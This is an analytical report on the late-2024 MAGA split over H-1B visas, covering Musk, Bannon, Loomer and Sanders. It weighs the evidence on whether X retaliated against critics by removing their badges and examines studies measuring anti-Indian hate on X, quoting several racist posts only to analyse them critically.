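The influence of tech billionaires became a prominent issue the same Thursday. Loomer had asked on Christmas Day whether DOGE was real or a "vanity project". Now she suggested that it was meant to redirect public money to "the pet projects of tech bro billionaires". When Musk called her a troll, she answered that he had only recently "bought" his way into MAGA and had donated only to influence immigration policy. At 12:34 that afternoon she predicted that Trump and Musk would soon fall out. The New Republic's *Steve Bannon Joins War Against Elon Musk as MAGA Implodes* shows the post with its timestamp. That night Loomer and several other critics of Musk lost their verification badges on X, which they took as retaliation.

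Another right-wing user asked how DOGE had gone from cutting waste to explaining "why we need to import more immigrants". In one sense the two had been connected from the start, because Krishnan's November post replied to Musk's request for DOGE ideas. Few people seem to have noticed, and by then the fight no longer depended on Krishnan. *Divisions are forming among Trump supporters after Elon Musk sparks a debate* (Price, 2024), an Associated Press report from 27 December, described an argument that now included American culture, free speech online, the tech wing's new influence and what Trump's movement stood for.

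Bannon joined the dispute that Friday. On his show, *War Room*, he called the visa "a scam by the oligarchs in Silicon Valley" to give American jobs to "indentured servants" and pay them less. On Gettr, a right-wing rival to X, he demanded that the programme be "zeroed-out". He told Axios that he had helped start the debate earlier in December with a Gettr post about how little the large technology companies did for Black and Hispanic Americans. His claim is self-serving and hard to test, but it suggests that the populist wing would have raised the issue even without Krishnan's appointment.

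People closer to Trump's family also took sides. Michael Seifert, chief executive of an online marketplace with Donald Trump Jr. on its board, wrote on Friday that the H-1B was "destroying the lives of American workers".

Musk made two posts that day that turned a policy dispute into a personal one. In the afternoon Scott Adams, the cartoonist and conservative commentator, wrote that MAGA was copying the Democrats' way of losing elections "while feeling good about themselves". Musk agreed, and added that "those contemptible fools must be removed from the Republican Party, root and stem". He later said that he had meant "hateful, unrepentant racists". There were many racist posts he could have been objecting to, but Adams had written about losing elections, so many opponents of the H-1B assumed that Musk meant them. Axios' *Musk calls MAGA element "contemptible fools" as virtual civil war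 brews* (2024) quoted a post in which Loomer tagged Trump and wrote, "The Trump base is being replaced by Big Tech executives."

Musk's second post came just before midnight. He wrote that he and many of the people who built SpaceX, Tesla and hundreds of other companies were in America because of the H-1B. He told a critic, obscenely, to back off, and promised to "go to war on this issue" on a scale the critic could not imagine. Axios' *Trump sides with Musk in H-1B fight* (2024) and a Reuters report carried by New India Abroad place the post late on 27 December, though some Indian reports date it the 28th because of the time difference. It was his least hedged defence of the programme, with no mention of the top 0.1% and no proposal for reform.

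### Musk's change of position

Trump sided with Musk on Saturday, 28 December, telling the *New York Post* that he had "always liked the visas". Bannon called Musk a "toddler" the same day. Although Musk had apparently won, he softened his position on Sunday.

An X user wrote that America should attract the world's "elite talent" but that the H-1B was the wrong way to do it. Musk replied that this was "easily fixed" by raising the minimum salary significantly and charging employers a yearly fee for each H-1B worker, which would make hiring from overseas "materially more expensive" than hiring at home. He added, "I've been very clear that the program is broken and needs major reform."

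Musk had not been very clear about it that week. On Christmas Day he had complained that the visa process was too slow and painful for employers, and four days later he wanted to make it cost them more. NewsDrum treated the new post as an apparent retraction, while Roytburg described it as a softening. Roytburg's description seems fairer, because Musk still wanted foreign engineers. A high salary floor would also suit his argument about exceptional talent, since employers would pay it only for people they badly wanted. But he had stopped defending the existing programme, which he had promised on Friday night to go to war for.

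The concession at least partly addressed Coulter's and Shanahan's complaint about cheap labour, and might have ended a dispute that was only about visa rules. It did little to satisfy Bannon, who on Monday, 30 December, called for "reparations" to Americans who had lost out to H-1B workers and for the deportation of those workers, according to The Daily Beast's *Steve Bannon Escalates MAGA Civil War With Call for ‘Reparations’*.

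The next day Bannon turned to Musk's standing in the movement. He said Musk's money had earned him "a place at the table", but that converts like Musk should sit at the back and study for years. If they went to the pulpit in their first week and started lecturing people, he said, "we're going to rip your face off". A salary floor could not have settled this complaint about converts. Mediaite's *Steve Bannon Tells MAGA ‘Convert’ Elon Musk To ‘Sit in the Back’* also quotes him saying that the fight was about "money and power" and had nothing to do with race.

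### Bernie Sanders and the left-wing case

Opposition to the H-1B also came from the left. On 2 January 2025 Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont issued a statement against Musk's position, titled *WE NEED MAJOR REFORMS IN THE H-1B PROGRAM*. He argued that companies mainly used the visa to replace well-paid Americans with "low-wage indentured servants", because cheaper workers meant larger profits for billionaire owners.

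Several of Sanders's examples were about Musk's own company, Tesla. It had laid off more than 7,500 American workers in 2024 while winning approval to employ thousands on H-1B visas. It had hired H-1B workers as associate accountants for as little as $58,000 a year and associate mechanical engineers for as little as $70,000. To Sanders, those did not sound like jobs for the top 0.1%. He also asked why American employers were using the visa for dog trainers, massage therapists and English teachers.

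The salaries are his best evidence because they test Musk's claim about exceptional talent. The layoffs are weaker evidence, since a company can lay off one kind of worker while it is short of another. His broader figures have the same problem. They show that the 30 largest H-1B employers laid off at least 85,000 people in 2022 and 2023 while hiring more than 34,000 new H-1B workers.

On 15 January Sanders proposed an amendment to the Laken Riley Act, a bill on the detention of immigrants that the Senate was then debating. In *Sanders Calls on Colleagues to Support His H-1B Amendment* he described four changes:

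- Congress would double the main H-1B fee, raising more than $370 million a year to pay for nearly 20,000 scholarships for American students in science and technology.
- The prevailing wage for an H-1B job would rise to at least the local median wage.
- Companies could not replace laid-off American workers with H-1B workers.
- H-1B workers could change employers easily.

The bill became law later that month without the amendment.

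Sanders and Musk had reached surprisingly similar positions on the cost of hiring guest workers. Sanders said it should "never be cheaper" to hire a guest worker than an American, and Musk had proposed making it significantly more expensive. Schwartz (2025), in *An ugly debate over immigration reveals cracks in the fragile Trump coalition*, thought many Trump supporters might also agree with Sanders. They did on wages, but they disagreed with him about what should happen to the workers. Sanders wanted H-1B holders to have more freedom to leave a bad employer, while Bannon wanted to send them home.

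### Bannon's campaign against Musk

Mark Krikorian, who runs the Center for Immigration Studies, a group that wants less immigration, took the setback less hard than Bannon did. He told Politico that the technology executives had helped Trump win and "he owes them", but that they did not understand the politics of the issue and "over Christmas week, they got a lesson". AlterNet's *'They got a lesson'* summarised the interview.

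In an interview that the Italian newspaper *Corriere della Sera* published on 8 January, Bannon said, "I will have Elon Musk run out of here by Inauguration Day." He called Musk "a truly evil guy" and said he had made it "my personal thing to take this guy down". He wanted Trump's staff to deny Musk full access to the White House and said Musk should go back to South Africa. Axios' *Bannon vows to have Musk "run out" of the White House* (2025) reported the remarks after Breitbart, the right-wing website Bannon used to run, published extracts in English.

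The dispute had grown beyond the H-1B. Bannon said that "tech overlords" had gamed the whole immigration system, and that Musk's aim was "techno-feudalism on a global scale". Stein (2025), in *The Washington Post*, reported that Bannon was preparing a broader effort to limit Musk's influence over Trump's agenda. That effort would be difficult because Musk had given Republicans more than $277 million for the 2024 elections.

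On 17 January Bannon told National Public Radio that the dispute had come to a head over H-1B visas but was really "a fundamental chasm". He said he had joined in because of Musk's contempt for Trump's voters. Musk had promoted a post that described American workers with a slur for the mentally disabled, and had called his opponents racists. Bannon's explanation fits poorly with his earlier boast that he had helped start the debate before Musk said anything. He probably already opposed the visa, and the insults gave him a reason to attack Musk personally.

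In *Steve Bannon says MAGA populism will win*, Inskeep (2025) pressed Bannon on why Trump had listened to the other side. "Let's see how that plays out," Bannon replied. He acknowledged that his disagreement with Trump over skilled immigration went well beyond the H-1B. Trump had spoken of giving the best foreign graduates green cards with their diplomas, while Bannon wanted to give them exit visas and a month to leave.

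### Ramaswamy's exit from DOGE

Within hours of the inauguration on 20 January, officials confirmed that Ramaswamy was leaving DOGE, which put Musk in sole charge, as Beaumont and Cooper (2025) reported for the Associated Press. Ramaswamy had written his post on American culture 25 days earlier.

The official reason for Ramaswamy's departure from DOGE was that he planned to run for elected office and had to leave to do so (Michigan Public, *Ramaswamy leaves Trump's 'DOGE' cost-cutting commission*, 2025). A person close to him told Otterbein and Wren that the office was governor of Ohio (*Ramaswamy will leave DOGE*, 2025). Ramaswamy gave much the same reason on Fox News a week later. He denied any falling-out with Musk, called his departure the result of a "mutual discussion", and said that Musk approached the work through technology while he had preferred constitutional law and legislation.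 Hetzner still concluded that Ramaswamy's own words had "ultimately" undone him (*Vivek Ramaswamy breaks silence on Musk and DOGE exit*, 2025).

The evidence for that comes from anonymous sources. *The New York Times* reported that Trump had been "privately unhappy" with Ramaswamy's post and disliked being dragged into the fight. Politico reported that Musk had let it be known that he wanted Ramaswamy out. Both accounts appear in *Vivek Ramaswamy's rant about America prizing 'mediocrity over excellence' reportedly upset Trump* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025). One of Politico's sources said that "they wanted him out before the tweet" and dropped him once it appeared. Another, close to DOGE, said Musk did not think Ramaswamy could campaign and do the job at the same time. Deccan Herald reprinted these remarks.

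If the first of those sources is right, the post sped up a departure that Ramaswamy's colleagues already wanted. The Ohio campaign was another reason for him to leave, and would have been enough by itself. Trump had reportedly told him that he would be a good fit for JD Vance's Senate seat before Ohio's governor, Mike DeWine, chose Jon Husted to fill it. That suggests Trump's annoyance had limits, although a Senate seat would also have been a graceful way to move Ramaswamy out of DOGE.

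Later accounts stated the link more firmly. In September 2025, Roytburg wrote that Ramaswamy had reportedly been "kicked out" after a post defending H-1B visas upset Trump. No named person confirmed that version in the January reporting. It is also inconsistent with Musk's earlier behavior, because he defended Ramaswamy on 26 and 27 December. If Musk did push him out three weeks later, the post's sympathy for foreign engineers was probably not the reason.

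## Did Musk use X against the critics?

The critics who lost their verification badges on the night of 26 December had been attacking Musk on X, which he owned. He had bought the platform partly because he thought it had limited conservative speech unfairly, and he described himself as a "free speech absolutist". In February 2024 he said of his critics, "I don't attempt to silence them even on a platform that I own", as quoted in The Independent's *How Laura Loomer and other far-right users saw their X engagements plummet*.

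The critics believed that X removed the badges in retaliation. Several news organisations documented the removals, but X gave no public reason for them, so the case for retaliation is circumstantial. If the critics were right, Musk used a major political forum to penalise people who disagreed with him about policy, shortly before taking a leading role in the new administration.

### Who lost a badge

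According to Axios' *MAGA vs. Musk*, Loomer reported the loss on Thursday night at around the same time as Gavin Wax, then president of the New York Young Republican Club, and Owen Shroyer, a host on the conspiracy site Infowars. Shroyer said he had been told his account was "under review". Loomer also said she could no longer take paying subscribers.

By Friday, NBC News had found at least 14 conservative accounts that reported losing their badges (NBC Washington's *Elon Musk accused of censoring conservatives on X who disagree with him*). Preston Parra, the 23-year-old chairman of a pro-Trump group called ConservativePAC, told CNN that about 53 accounts affiliated with his organisation had lost theirs, including Loomer's (O'Sullivan, 2024, *MAGA opponents of Elon Musk*). The group said that its own page had also lost its verification (The New Republic's *Elon Musk’s Newest Critics on X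 Just Paid the Price*). The two counts are compatible, because NBC's was a minimum and Parra was in a position to know how many affiliates he had. But he was also accusing Musk of a "political takedown", and nobody outside the group appears to have checked his number.

The accounts NBC reviewed were all still active on Friday, but Loomer said X had locked hers for 12 hours for sharing private information. She said the post contained a Federal Election Commission document with the address blurred out (The Independent's *MAGA civil war ramps up*). She had recently apologised to Krishnan for publishing donation records that included personal details, so X may have had an ordinary reason for the lock, regardless of what happened to her badge.

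### What a lost badge costs

Before Musk bought Twitter, the company gave badges to well-known people whose identities it had confirmed. Under Musk, the badge became part of a paid subscription. Individuals can get one by subscribing to X Premium, and organisations can pay for a badge and extend it to affiliated accounts. X's listed American prices in 2025 were $1,000 a month plus $50 for each affiliate, so an organisation with 53 affiliates would pay $3,650 a month.

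X tells organisations that the subscription will get more people to see posts by them and their affiliates, and it ranks subscribers' replies higher in conversations. Only subscribers can receive a share of advertising revenue, and by 2026 X also required 500 followers and five million views over three months. The accounts in NBC's review had lost this income and the ability to sell subscriptions to their followers, and some of their owners worried about whether they could keep posting.

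Loomer later estimated that the suppression of her account had cost her $50,000. No independent figure is available for comparison because CNN could not establish how much she had been earning from subscribers. But she had more than 1.4 million followers and described the money as her livelihood, so the loss was probably serious for her.

### Musk's two rules

Musk made two statements that Thursday about how X treats accounts. The first was "a reminder" that an account's reach would "decline significantly" if the credible, paying users who muted or blocked it far outnumbered those who liked its posts. NBC reported that he posted this about an hour before the first complaints about badges, while Axios reported a gap of a few hours.

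The rule was not new. The ranking code Twitter published in 2023 already gave heavy weight to signs that a user did not want to see a post, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm*. The rule also made arguing with Musk risky for anyone who depended on X. He had told his followers, who numbered 219 million by the following spring, to "ignore" Loomer. If enough of his paying followers muted or blocked her, her posts would reach fewer people without anyone at X changing her account. But the rule concerns how widely X distributes posts and does not explain a missing badge.

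Musk's second statement came later that night. He wrote that accounts in coordinated campaigns to mute or block others "will themselves be categorized – correctly – as spam", and added, "Live by the spam, die by the spam." The Journal's *Elon Musk accused of censoring far-right accounts amid immigration row* (2024) reproduces the post. This rule could in principle lead to a penalty against an account, and X does forbid platform manipulation. But Musk did not say that the penalty included losing a badge, and he named no offenders. None of that week's reports included evidence that Loomer, Wax or Shroyer had organised mass blocking.

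Mario Nawfal, a popular X broadcaster and an ally of Musk, translated the post as "Play stupid games, win stupid prizes". Musk replied, "Yes." Loomer took this as an admission of retaliation, according to Mediaite's *Laura Loomer Calls Out Elon Musk's 'Retaliation'*. She read too much into it, because Nawfal was paraphrasing a threat against organised blocking, not opposition to a visa. Even so, Musk was clearly content for people to think his opponents had brought some punishment on themselves, at a time when dozens of them were asking why their badges had disappeared.

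### Retaliation or a lost organisation account?

The timing is the best evidence of retaliation, but it is weaker than it looks because the critics had been attacking Musk and Ramaswamy all day. Anything X did to their accounts that night, for any reason, would have come right after criticism of Musk.

The badges may also have disappeared together for an innocent reason. Late on Thursday Shawn Farash, a pro-Trump media figure, suggested that ConservativePAC had lost its status as a verified organisation and that this had triggered a review of its affiliates' badges. "It wasn't 'retaliation'," he wrote, predicting that the check marks would return shortly (The Daily Beast's *MAGA Civil Warriors*). By Friday a volunteer on X had drafted a correction that said much the same about ConservativeOG, a media brand that Parra also ran. The draft, in Birdwatch Archive, cited only X's general rules.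 Those rules do support the mechanism, since X immediately removes all affiliates' badges when an organisation cancels its subscription.

The pattern of losses fits this explanation fairly well. Many of the users NBC found said they were affiliated with ConservativeOG. Ryan Fournier, the chairman of Students for Trump, wrote that his ConservativeOG badge had gone and that he had "no clue why". The Independent also listed Kylie Jane Kremer, another pro-Trump activist, among those affected, although she was calling for unity and insisted that nobody she knew in MAGA had turned on Musk. The reports do not mention any losses for Ann Coulter or Matt Gaetz, who had criticised the tech wing to much larger audiences than most of Parra's affiliates had. Someone targeting Musk's most damaging critics would probably have chosen different accounts.

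But Farash's theory does not explain why the organisation lost its status. The volunteer wrote in the draft only that it happened "for an unknown reason". Parra evidently did not believe he had cancelled anything, and X reserves the right to remove any badge without notice and "at its sole discretion". X could therefore have retaliated through a single decision against ConservativePAC, with the affiliates then losing their badges automatically. Parra told The Dallas Express, a small regional site, that X had also acted against another organisation, Public Square, while it was discussing the H-1B. Two such losses in one night would be hard to explain as chance, but the site printed his claim without confirming it.

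Loomer's case is harder to explain than most. On 28 December she asked Musk to restore her badge and described herself as a paying Premium user. If she had her own subscription, she should not have needed ConservativePAC's. Musk's allies said she had changed her profile picture. Doing so does remove a badge until X has reviewed the account again, which can take several business days. Loomer called their claim "a lie by X". Even if it was true, it could account for only one of the missing badges.

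### X's silence and its record

NBC, Axios, The Daily Beast and The Dallas Express all asked X for an explanation and got none. X's silence is weak evidence, because the company did not normally answer reporters, and since Musk's staff cuts it had often been difficult to learn why it had restricted an account. Axios concluded that the censorship claims were "difficult to verify", and noted that conservatives had long complained of hidden limits on their reach without explicit proof. That caution makes most sense for claims about reach, which outsiders cannot see, but anyone could see that the badges had gone. Musk's own silence is stronger evidence than his company's, because he was posting almost constantly that week and could easily have said so if ConservativePAC's subscription had simply lapsed.

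Musk's record also makes the accusation more plausible. He removed *The New York Times*'s verification badge in 2023. *Twitter appears to throttle New York Times* (Tani, 2023) reported, using data on 300,000 influential users, that engagement with posts linking to the newspaper fell abruptly from late July of that year, while engagement with links to CNN, the BBC and *The Washington Post* did not. In 2024 X suspended the journalist Ken Klippenstein for sharing a document about JD Vance that Iranian hackers had allegedly stolen from Trump's campaign.

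Another episode shows how hard such cases are to judge. In January 2024 X removed the accounts of several journalists and podcasters, including Klippenstein, and soon restored them. Musk said a routine sweep for spam had caught them by mistake. Several of them had recently criticised the Israeli government, according to The Deep Dive's *Control X*, so people could see the removals as either an accident or a punishment.

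X went further against some accounts on the far right. Around New Year it suspended some "Groypers", followers of the white nationalist Nick Fuentes, and others lost their badges. Fuentes said the suspended accounts all belonged to critics of Israel and of the H-1B programme. Musk replied that complaining of censorship while getting millions of views was proof of stupidity. Readers attached a correction to his reply, noting that the suspended accounts could no longer post at all, but the correction soon disappeared (Washington Examiner's *Elon Musk gets fact-checked on X for dismissing platform suspensions*).

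These suspensions could be ordinary enforcement, since X bans hateful conduct and the Groypers are notorious for it. If so, the enforcement was very selective. X had suspended only one of the 85 accounts that researchers found posting hateful material about Indians over those two weeks, according to The American Bazaar. So X was neither removing bigots in general nor silencing everyone who opposed Indian immigration.

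### Lost views and payments in 2025

Loomer had her badge back by about 24 January 2025, within a month of losing it. She said that X was still withholding her income and hiding her posts (The Daily Beast's *‘Loyal’ Laura Loomer’s Claims Censorship by ‘Trump Official’ Elon Musk*). None of these reports says when, or whether, Wax, Shroyer and Parra's other affiliates recovered theirs. Farash was therefore right about Loomer's check mark, though "shortly" was optimistic. If X was still withholding her income, as she said, that is better evidence of retaliation than the loss of her badge, because a review that had already ended in her favour would not explain it.

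In April *The New York Times* published an analysis of view counts for three people who had attacked Musk over visas. The Independent summarised the results:

- Loomer's average daily views fell from over 200,000 in late December to around 50,000 in early January. In February, when she and Musk were replying to each other more, they rose to nearly 300,000.
- Anastasia Maria Loupis, another far-right influencer, fell from over 200,000 to the low tens of thousands.
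- Shroyer fell from hundreds of thousands to the low tens of thousands.

Some of this decline was to be expected, since late December was the height of a very public fight and interest in the people involved was bound to fade. The newspaper also found no obvious connection between Loomer's reach and her access to Premium, which suggests that the missing badge was not the main cause. But fading interest does not explain why a second account opened by Loupis reached more people than her original one despite having fewer followers. Something was apparently limiting the first account. It may have been a deliberate restriction, or the mutes and blocks the account had collected, which would lower its reach under Musk's first rule. Shroyer suspected that someone was manipulating reach, but he did not blame Musk, saying instead that people Musk had given power to might be abusing it.

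The same article has the closest thing to an admission, saying Musk had indicated that he may have removed some users from the Premium programme. It does not identify the users or give a reason, so it does not settle whether he used X against the critics.

Loupis said in January 2025 that she would sue. A lawsuit might have forced X to hand over internal records, but none is known to have done so. X did publish the code behind its main feed on 20 January 2026, and Musk promised to update it every four weeks (PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026)). The new system is meant to predict what each user will like and to avoid posts that might lead to a block, according to CGTN's *X open-sources feed algorithm, with AI-driven scoring at its core* (2026). That is broadly in line with what Musk had said about reach, but the code is more than a year newer than the dispute, and it governs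 which posts people see. X's account records would show who ended ConservativePAC's verified status on 26 December 2024 and why, but the company has not made them public.

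## How much of the backlash was anti-Indian prejudice?

Axios judged at the time that the backlash came from both anti-Indian racism and Krishnan's views on immigration, and that it "quickly turned openly racist". That seems right, but nobody has measured how much of the criticism was racist. Researchers have counted hateful posts, slurs and threats, and pollsters have asked Indian Americans about their experiences. Their work makes it fairly clear that online hostility to Indians rose around the time of the dispute and reached a very large audience, but not what share of Krishnan's critics, or of critics of the H-1B visa, took part.

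### Objections to a policy and objections to a people

Some critics objected to a policy. Ann Coulter, for example, complained that H-1B workers cannot easily leave their employer, an objection that applies equally to workers of any nationality.

Others claimed that Indians as a group get their visas with fake degrees, are dirty, or are less intelligent than white people. A forged degree is a reason to refuse the applicant who used it, but those who made the fraud claim attributed the dishonesty to a whole nationality.

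Still others denied that a person of Indian origin could be American at all, even as a citizen. One post with nearly a million views played on the old name for Native Americans, saying "We took this country from the Indians once" and promising to do so again. Krishnan had been a citizen for eight years by then. People born in the United States have been treated the same way. CNN reported that when Kash Patel, the New York-born director of the FBI, wished his followers a happy Diwali in October 2025, a far-right pastor told him to go home and worship his "sand demons".

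Many posts mixed these objections. One poster told readers that Musk wanted to replace them with a cheap Indian, using a slur for "Indian". Bernie Sanders made the same complaint about cheap labour without the slur. Media Matters recorded Stew Peters, a far-right broadcaster who has praised Hitler, calling the H-1B visa "the replacement of White Americans through legal loopholes". He used no slurs, but he objected to the workers' race. A keyword search will therefore miss some racist posts and catch some that are only about policy.

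### Loomer's remarks about Indians

Loomer began with Krishnan's views on green cards and the issue of jobs for American science and engineering students. The Nation (2024), a left-wing magazine unsympathetic to her, called her point about students "semi-legitimate". It said she made the point after "a few deeply racist forays", but she apparently made it before them.

On Christmas Eve an Indian immigrant told Laura Loomer that opposing skilled immigration was "fundamentally anti-American". She answered that "white Europeans" had built the country, "Not third world invaders from India", and asked why Indians relieved themselves in the water they drank. In another post she wrote, "The average IQ in India is 76." The Independent's *‘Should MAGA stay home in 2026?’* quotes these remarks. Even if the IQ figure were right, it would be a poor argument about visas, because employers choose individual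 engineers with degrees and can't judge an applicant by a national average.

Loomer denied being racist. "It's not racist against Indians to want the original MAGA policies I voted for," she wrote, according to Firstpost. A person can indeed want fewer H-1B visas without disliking Indians. But her earlier comments about invaders, intelligence and hygiene do not follow from that position, so her denial does not defend them.

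She made similar remarks after the dispute. When Shri Thanedar, an Indian-born Democratic congressman from Michigan, filed an impeachment motion against Trump in April 2025, she responded with the stereotype of Indians as scammers. She has also repeatedly told Indian-origin members of Congress to go back to India, according to Newslaundry's *Why is the India Today Conclave platforming an anti-Indian racist?* (2026).

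In March 2026 Loomer spoke at that conference, in New Delhi, after deleting most of the posts. She said she had no hatred for India or Hindus, admitted "I shouldn't have said some of the things that I said", and apologised "if my remarks offended people". She refused to apologise for her comments on the H-1B, saying her job was "to speak for Americans". Rajdeep Sardesai, an Indian television anchor, told her from the audience that regret was not enough and called her "brazenly racist" (Mediaite's *Laura Loomer Gets Eviscerated At India Today Conclave*). Her apology was half-hearted, but she did separate her case against the visa from her insults, which she had not done in 2024.

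### The study of 128 posts

The most widely quoted figures on the backlash come from the Center for the Study of Organized Hate, a think tank in Washington. Udupa, Chopra and colleagues (2025), in *Anti-Indian Hate on X*, examined posts from 22 December 2024 to 3 January 2025. They worked mostly by hand:

1. They searched X for words such as "H1B", "Indians" and "immigration", and for anti-Indian slurs.
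2. From the results they picked out accounts that promoted white supremacist or xenophobic ideas.
3. They followed those accounts' reposts and follower networks to find similar ones, a method known as snowball sampling.
4. From this larger collection they chose 128 posts by 85 accounts.

The researchers describe the last step in selecting posts in two ways. In one place they say they chose the posts that best represented the main themes, and in another that they chose the posts with the most views. These rules would produce different samples, but under either one the researchers were looking for hateful posts and kept prominent examples.

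By 3 January the 128 posts had 138.54 million views, an average of about 1.08 million each. Thirty-six had more than a million, and 12 of those presented Indians as a demographic threat to white America. The most viewed, at 17.4 million, was a video of a white man imitating Indian street-food sellers. In another, with 9 million views, a user wrote that they would rather have "illegal Mexicans than legal Indians". A third, with 8.1 million, showed a boy apparently putting his head in cow dung, with a warning that "these people" would replace American workers through the H-1B visa. Those three posts accounted for about a quarter of all the views.

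The researchers put 47 posts in a broad xenophobia category and 35 in one about dirt and hygiene. Nine posts used the most common anti-Indian slur or a variant of it. Only 11 mentioned the H-1B or other visa programmes. Most of these widely seen posts therefore didn't discuss the policy that had supposedly provoked them, though a sample chosen this way can't show whether that was true of hateful posts in general.

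The study is most useful on X's enforcement. Of the 128 posts, 125 were still up on 3 January, and X had suspended one of the 85 accounts. It had marked eight posts as sensitive and limited the visibility of one. Most of the posts were then between three and seven days old, so X may have removed more later. The researchers also applied X's rules themselves, and described the posts as breaking the rules in one place and "potentially" breaking them in another. A mocking video about street food may not have broken them, but many of the other posts clearly did, since X prohibits degrading stereotypes about people's race or national origin.

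Sixty-four of the 85 accounts were paying X for Premium, the subscription that provides the badges Musk's critics had just lost, and some may have been earning money from their posts. This doesn't show that paying users were more racist than others, because X promotes subscribers' replies and a search for widely seen posts will therefore tend to find subscribers.

The researchers also argue that X gave anti-Indian posts unusual reach. One account with 14,300 followers got 12.3 million views on a post about incompetent Indian factory workers. But the researchers had searched for viral posts, and nearly any viral post is seen by far more people than follow its author. Their comparison of posts from a single account is better evidence. The man who preferred "illegal Mexicans" got fewer than 150,000 views on each of his other new posts that day. A fair test would make this comparison for many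 accounts, and the study describes only a few.

None of this evidence shows what share of the criticism was racist. Someone would have to take a random sample of all the posts criticising Krishnan or the H-1B in those two weeks and classify each as racist or not. Udupa and colleagues did not attempt this. They acknowledge that replies to Ramaswamy covered the unfairness of the H-1B system, its abuse by companies, outsourcing and Trump's promises to his base, and say that racism accompanied these themes and was "often interwoven" with them.

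### Was the hatred organised?

Udupa and colleagues go further, seeing a "compelling case" that this was "organized, systematic hatred, fanned by powerful actors". The think tank Center for the Study of Organized Hate called it a "campaign" in its announcement, *Surge in Anti-Indian Racism and Xenophobia on X After Krishnan Appointment* (2025).

Their evidence that the same themes kept recurring is weak. The stereotypes were old, and the main slur had been in use on the message board 4chan since 2015, so thousands of strangers could have repeated them without any plan. The accounts were connected partly because the researchers had found them by following connections. Showing organisation would require evidence such as identical wording posted at the same moment, shared operators or private instructions, and they report none. The claim "fanned by powerful actors" is easier to defend because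 Loomer had a large following.

In March 2026 the Network Contagion Research Institute, which tracks how extremist ideas spread online, published a larger study that revived the claim. It covered about 24,600 anti-Indian posts on X from 2025, each with at least ten likes, which together had more than 300 million views. American Kahani's *Return of the Dotbusters?* reported that three accounts drew over 10% of the likes and 20% of the reposts, and its headline described a "coordinated" campaign. The American Bazaar wrote that the findings disproved the idea of a grassroots movement.

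Nearly 14,000 people wrote the posts, fewer than two each on average, and the three leading accounts wrote 525, about 2% of the total (IANS's *Anti-India hate surges online amid immigration debate in US*). These figures do not support the claim that a few accounts coordinated the posts. A few accounts did attract much of the attention, but that is normal on social media and can happen without coordination. Some of the most influential accounts reportedly had links to white nationalist networks, so some coordination is plausible. But the study covers 2025, so it cannot show what happened in the last week of December 2024.

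### Slurs, threats and the later study

Counts that did not start with Krishnan's critics give better evidence that hostility rose. The company Moonshot counts slurs and threats every month in extremist parts of 4chan, X and other sites. It works with Stop AAPI Hate, a group that campaigns against racism towards Asian Americans and Pacific Islanders. Slurs against South Asians rose 75%, from 36,136 in November 2024 to 63,258 in January 2025 (The Hill's *Group finds anti-Asian hate surging following Trump election*). Threats of violence against Asians rose 59% from November to December, and three-quarters of the threats in December and January were aimed at South Asians.

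Stop AAPI Hate's *A New Extreme* (2025) linked the December surge to the H-1B dispute, which was then at its height. The timing fits, but the dispute was not the only cause. Slurs against East Asians rose by 51% between November and January, which the group attributed partly to news about the Chinese companies DeepSeek and TikTok. These forums were becoming more hostile to Asians generally, and the dispute probably added to that hostility. The counts come from places where people already used slurs freely, so they are weak evidence of what ordinary Trump voters thought.

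The hostility continued after the dispute. In August 2025, Moonshot counted nearly 57,200 slurs against South Asians, the third-highest monthly total since it began counting in January 2023, and 879 threats, second only to December 2024 (Stop AAPI Hate (2025)).

In a later study for the Center for the Study of Organized Hate, *Anti-Indian Racism on X*, Naik and Chopra (2025) collected 5,124 posts from 1 July to 7 September 2025 and kept the 680 with at least 1,500 views. Those 680 posts had 281.2 million views in total. Naik and Chopra classified 474 of them (69.7%) as being about deportation, invasion and stolen jobs, and 121 as slurs and mockery. Another 74 concerned a fatal crash in Florida involving a Sikh truck driver, and these drew a third of the views despite being only 11% of the posts.

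The 69.7% figure is less informative than it looks, because the search terms included "Deport Indians", "Indians stealing jobs" and "H1B scam", which mostly turn up posts about deportation, jobs and visas. The discarded posts, about 87% of the original collection, each had fewer than 1,500 views, so most of the posts had a small audience.

The later study counted 281.2 million views of anti-Indian racist posts on X, about twice the 138.54 million in the earlier one, but it covered more than five times as many days and the researchers chose the posts differently, as the table shows. The increase is therefore not evidence that anti-Indian racism on X doubled between the two studies.

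| Study | Period | Posts included | Number | Views |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Udupa and colleagues | 22 December 2024 to 3 January 2025 | Hateful posts picked by hand | 128 | 138.54 million |
| Naik and Chopra | 1 July to 7 September 2025 | Keyword matches with at least 1,500 views | 680 | 281.2 million |
| Network Contagion Research Institute | 2025 | Anti-Indian posts with at least 10 likes | About 24,600 | Over 300 million |

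The institute's own series is a better guide to the trend because it uses one method throughout. By its count, the weekly number of anti-Indian posts on X tripled during 2025.

### What Indian Americans experienced

Surveys show much less change offline. *Indian Americans in a Time of Turbulence* (Vaishnav, Badrinathan and colleagues, 2026) reports a YouGov survey of 1,000 Indian American adults, conducted between November 2025 and January 2026. About half said they had personally faced discrimination since the start of 2025, nearly the same share as in the 2020 and 2024 surveys.

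The online hostility may still have done harm. In the same survey, 48% said they saw racist posts about Indians very or somewhat often. One in four reported being called a slur since the start of 2025, 9% reported physical threats, and 4% reported assault. Fear of discrimination led 31% to avoid discussing politics on social media and 19% to avoid wearing Indian clothes in public. Vaishnav and colleagues suggest that such caution may partly explain why reported discrimination has not risen, since less visible people are harder to target. That is plausible, but the survey cannot test it.

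Another survey, conducted by NORC at the University of Chicago for Stop AAPI Hate, did find a rise in the share of South Asian adults who had experienced a hate act, from 43% in 2023 to 54% in 2024. Krishnan's appointment came nine days before the end of 2024, so it can explain very little of that increase, and Kamala Harris's campaign is a likelier cause. For Asian Americans and Pacific Islanders as a whole, the figure was 53% in 2024 and nearly half in 2025, according to The American Bazaar. Neither survey suggests that the dispute caused a jump in offline racism.

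Indian American politicians disagreed about what to call the attacks. Thanedar described them as "Hinduphobic". Udupa and colleagues rejected the word because the posts also targeted Sikhs and because, they argued, Hindu nationalists use it to deflect criticism. Udupa and colleagues were right that the hostility extended to anyone who seemed Indian. But 18 of the 128 posts in their sample were about cow dung or cow urine. Such posts partly mock Hindu customs, so Thanedar had some grounds for his description.

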